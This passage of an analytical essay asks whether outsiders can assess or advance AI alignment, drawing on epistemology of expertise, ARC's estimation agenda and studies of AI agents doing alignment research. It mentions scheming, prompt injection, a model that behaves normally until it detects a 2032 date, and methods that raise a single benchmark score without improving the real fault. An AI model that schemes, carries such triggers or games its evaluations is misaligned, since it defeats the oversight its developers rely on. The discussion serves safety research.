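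Goldman also warns that agreement among many experts adds little evidence if they formed their opinions by following one another. Many of the tournament's specialists came from one social movement, and superforecasters often know each other and compare forecasts. Both groups probably have fewer independent opinions than members.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018) is about fields where Goldman's best evidence isn't available. Anyone can test a mechanic's expertise by seeing whether the repaired car runs. Nguyen calls a field without such a simple test a cognitive island, because only people who already have expertise in it can recognise other experts. His examples include moral and aesthetic judgment. Someone with slightly poor judgment will choose poor advisers, learn from them, and choose worse advisers next time. Yudkowsky comes close to describing alignment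 as a cognitive island when he says the field can't recognise progress.

The century-scale forecasts fit Nguyen's description fairly well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. A safety researcher may conclude that these experts are unworried because they haven't learned the arguments, while a sceptic may conclude that the people who study the arguments are the ones who find them convincing. Each will therefore count different people as the experts, and the survey can't show which of them is right.

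Open Philanthropy's contest ran the risk Nguyen describes, because a panel with its own views decided which arguments deserved attention. Asking for challenges and rewarding sceptics reduced the danger of hearing only from allies, but a panel that misunderstood AI might still misjudge which challenge was the strongest. Forecasting near-term progress is not an island in Nguyen's sense, because everyone can see the results. People who want to avoid Nguyen's spiral can at least discount advisers who keep getting the checkable parts wrong, though a good record on those parts doesn't show that the rest of their advice is sound.

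Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) describes people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they lack the evidence or skills. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, promoted large doses of vitamin C as a remedy for illness, and medical researchers largely rejected his claims. Trespassers are often poorly placed to notice their mistakes because they lack the knowledge needed to recognise them.

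By this standard, the crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem did nothing worrying. She was working outside her field, but the firm's scientists could judge her answer before anyone relied on it. No one can judge a superforecaster's 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI in that way before acting on it.

The specialists are trespassing on other fields too. Ballantyne points out that many questions need evidence and methods from several fields. AI risk is such a question, because it depends on how machine learning develops, whether governments react in time, how armies use AI, and how easily anyone could kill people in remote places. A machine-learning researcher has no special training in most of these subjects, while a superforecaster has some experience predicting what governments do but little knowledge of how models learn.

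Ballantyne recommends that trespassers become less confident and work with people from the other fields. The tournament's mixed teams tried working together, but few people changed their forecasts. The advice to become less confident is harder to apply, because a very low probability is also a confident claim. The sceptics in the follow-up were 99.9% sure that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe this century. Taking Ballantyne's advice would probably raise their estimate of the risk, but it should lower that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is 99% sure of catastrophe.

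## Does solving the checkable parts advance the whole alignment problem?

People who doubt that outsiders can judge AI risk can still welcome their work on the parts of alignment that have a decisive test. This position is consistent with the contest record, but how much that work would help depends on whether the solved parts add up to a safe AI system.

A solved part counts towards the whole if three conditions hold.

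1. The test measures the property people want.
2. People understand how the part connects to the other parts.
3. Someone who can judge the whole puts the parts together.

The firm that asked InnoCentive's solvers for molecules to break the cross-links between proteins was well placed to use them. Its scientists could test the molecules on proteins, knew which product they were for, and would develop that product themselves.

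### What the conditions require

A score can rise while the property people want stays the same, as Wentworth expects of outsourced alignment work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, saw this when they had AI agents look for training methods that make models behave better. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is processing, and was scored on a single benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, the method closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 12% on the other. A contest that used only the first benchmark would have paid for that method.

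Teams that had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once did better, and their methods also helped on a benchmark the teams had never seen. So a seeker can improve the test, but only if it knows enough about the fault to choose varied benchmarks.

Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system helps explain why connections matter. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses the term for systems whose parts affect one another weakly, but not always negligibly. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, while the building takes days. An engineer can therefore study one room alone over a few hours, but over several days must also consider the other rooms, though only their average temperatures.

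Contest theorists rely on a similar idea when they recommend posting problems that people can split into independent parts. But Simon warned in his 1973 paper that an architect who divides a house into separate design problems may neglect the connections between them, so a later decision spoils an earlier one.

Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, describes this difficulty for AI in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, where he speaks only for himself. Checking neurons one at a time wouldn't rule out deception, because a single neuron can't be deceptive and deception lies in how neurons work together. Winer wants to divide a network into pieces that are simple and also unable to "conspire". Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one fault in a model's behaviour may worsen another, so when their agents worked on ten faults together, they rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly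 worse.

Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Together, the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but may be weak evidence if they all assume the same theory of how models behave.

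Suppose researchers start out thinking that the system is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each favourable result is twice as likely if it isn't scheming. Ten independent favourable results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten results is false, in which case they would be equally likely whether or not the system is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and more papers based on the same theory can't bring it much lower. One equally strong paper based on a different theory would cut it to about 5%.

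This is a good argument for bringing in outsiders, who are less likely to share the specialists' assumptions. But someone still has to notice that the ten papers depend on the same theory, which requires understanding the whole body of evidence.

### From a random network to a safe system

ARC's 2026 contest, in which entrants estimate a random network's average outputs, covers the first step of a longer plan. The hope, as Winer describes it, is that researchers would watch a network during training, record the structure that training adds, and use that structure to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. They would then train the network to lower that estimate.

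As the contest showed, estimates of a random network's average outputs can be checked decisively. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a formula-based method whose advantage over sampling grows with the number of neurons per layer. On networks with four layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It does worse as networks get deeper, which is why ARC wanted help. Outsiders can easily start working on this kind of problem. Winer thinks ARC can divide such work among academics who each understand a particular kind of function, including functions from condensed matter physics.

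However, a program can win on accuracy without helping with the rest of the plan. ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates, which never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer's example is the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds that 520 qualify, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts with a reason to expect half and corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives 50.000002%. The mechanistic estimate is much closer to the truth, though it would be poor if the reason were wrong. The distinction matters because sampling could make a dangerous system look safe.

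Researchers can test estimates for a small trained network in the same way, but they don't yet have a good general method for making them. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the "base case" and each step of training is the much harder "inductive step". Its formulas work on random networks because the neurons' totals stay close to a bell curve. Training creates patterns that the formulas don't account for, so ARC hopes to add "advice" that says which patterns matter. ARC examined three networks from *AlgZoo*, its collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, and fully understood the smallest but not the largest. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the problem, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

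Others disagree about how hard this step is. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant argues that nobody knows how to decide which patterns an explanation should spend its limited space on, and that ARC can't explain anything interesting until somebody works this out. Another replies that ARC's plan has since become more concrete and no longer needs this. An outsider could work on tiny trained networks now, because a computer can score the estimates. But ARC hasn't settled what form the advice should take, and Winer thinks the related problem of handling real-world data currently needs too much background to hand to others.

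Rare bad behaviour is harder to test for. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answer in a million random trials, its failure rate is probably below 3 in a million. If it handles a billion similar requests a day, it could still fail 3,000 times daily. The requests may also change after testing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

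In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the researchers define the task as estimating

P(C(M(x)) = 1)

where x is a random input, M(x) is the model's output, and C is a rule that gives 1 for the kind of output people are worried about. When the probability is very small, ordinary sampling almost always finds nothing, so it can't distinguish one in 10¹⁰ from one in 10²⁰.

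Methods from other fields can help. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, a kind of method physicists developed to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield. For example, if reaching a one-in-a-billion event means passing nine thresholds, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, researchers can estimate nine one-in-ten chances instead of waiting for the event itself.

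Researchers can test an estimate of one in a million decisively by running the model 100 million times and checking whether about 100 cases appear. For an estimate of one in a trillion, they may only have a check that could refute the estimate but not confirm it. Both checks also require someone to write the rule C. In the 2024 paper, C only had to judge a single word or part of a word. Nobody has a comparable rule for "undermines human control", and Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a system to.

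The last step is to conclude that a particular AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't test a system by giving it the chance to cause serious harm, so they must judge how much they can infer from other tests.

| Question | Strongest check now | Where outside solvers can enter |
|---|---|---|
| What are a random network's average outputs? | Decisive test | An open contest scored by software |
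| What are a trained network's average outputs? | Decisive test where sampling is affordable | Methods for tiny trained networks |
| How likely is a rare bad output? | Decisive test if researchers can afford enough runs to see it, otherwise refutation-only | Rare-event methods from other fields, and inputs that trigger the behaviour |
| Is this AI system safe? | Expert judgment, or no present check for far more capable systems | Counterexamples, and challenges to shared assumptions |

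In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano explains why he has returned to lead ARC. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks neural networks' behavior can very likely be explained, but that finding the explanations is less than 50% likely to be practical. Most of his doubt therefore concerns trained networks, so a better method for random networks can remove only a little of it.

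ARC could learn more from a proof that a step is impossible than from completing an easy step. If a mathematician proved that explanations for trained networks required too much computation, the plan would fail no matter how well ARC could handle random networks. Other mathematicians could check the proof even if they couldn't judge whether any AI system was safe.

### The same AI model on two kinds of task

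Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, has worked on both scored alignment tasks and open-ended research questions. Comparing its results on the two helps separate the effect of the task from the effect of the solver.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, gave it ten known faults, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. On each benchmark, its score was

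(trained model's score − untrained model's score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model's score)

The researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

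For all ten faults, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In most cases, the best methods also reduced the fault in longer conversations designed to provoke it. They worked on larger models too.

For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But these researchers were insiders who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' best method was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

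They also tested whether human ideas gave the agents a better starting point, and found no improvement. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas increased the variety of methods only briefly. Within about 20 attempts, the agents were trying much the same things as other teams. This is some evidence against the value of variety, which Jeppesen and Lakhani considered the main benefit of outsiders. However, all the ideas came from specialists, and none from an outsider such as a control engineer.

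*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The papers' authors graded its work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

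The agents handled the engineering, including a large literature review and hundreds of experiments. But they gave up ambitious ideas after small tests, and one that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, often for the same reasons the human authors later gave. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

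The studies suggest that a good way of scoring results can make up for poor research judgment, since an agent can try many methods and keep the best. The comparison is rough because Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference is a higher standard than improving on an untrained model.

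The evidence about human outsiders is weaker still. The agents were bad at abandoning dead ends and noticing when an experiment was too small, but a scientist from another field may have years of practice at both. So the agents' failure on open questions doesn't show that such a scientist would fail. Their success on scored tasks doesn't show that human outsiders would succeed either, because the agents had read the alignment literature and mostly followed it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one established approach.

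The studies make the fallback position less attractive for human outsiders. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. AI agents can therefore make many cheap attempts at the same tasks on which the contest record most favours human outsiders.

The agents' methods also have limited value for the whole problem so far. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last after extensive further training. They point out that some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. People would have to recognise such a fault before agents could be given a score to improve.

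### Choosing outsiders and supporting them

The UK's Alignment Project takes a different route. Experts choose people from many fields before the work is done and support them while they do it. UK AISI received at least 800 applications from 42 countries. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 projects, from 8 countries according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Total funding was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. An even split would give each project £450,000, many times a typical InnoCentive prize.

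Some grants went to people who are clearly from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict the kind of model that training will produce. But the number of grants can't be used to count outsiders, because one went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also sits on the project's advisory board.

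The programme offers help that a contest statement can't. AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges the open questions by discipline, so an economist can start with the economic ones. AISI can also provide an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout a project. An economist might prove a correct theorem about incentives that depends on an assumption no real AI system satisfies. The theorem could win a contest with a formal test, but an alignment researcher who talked to the economist every month would have a good chance of noticing the problem in time to change the assumption.

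This support should help people see how the parts connect, but someone still has to judge what the results of the 60 projects show together. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI think researchers lack a reliable way to combine such evidence. Choosing the projects also depends on expert judgment, and the Harvard diabetes contest showed how much experts can disagree about proposals. More than 700 applications failed, and nobody knows how many of them contained good ideas.

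AISI's overview of the programme mentions no findings from the projects, but the awards are recent. The government had planned a second round for summer 2026, but AISI now considers a similar programme unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. When results appear, it would be useful to compare them with those of alignment specialists who received similar sums. Reviewers should say which findings they would use before they learn who produced them.
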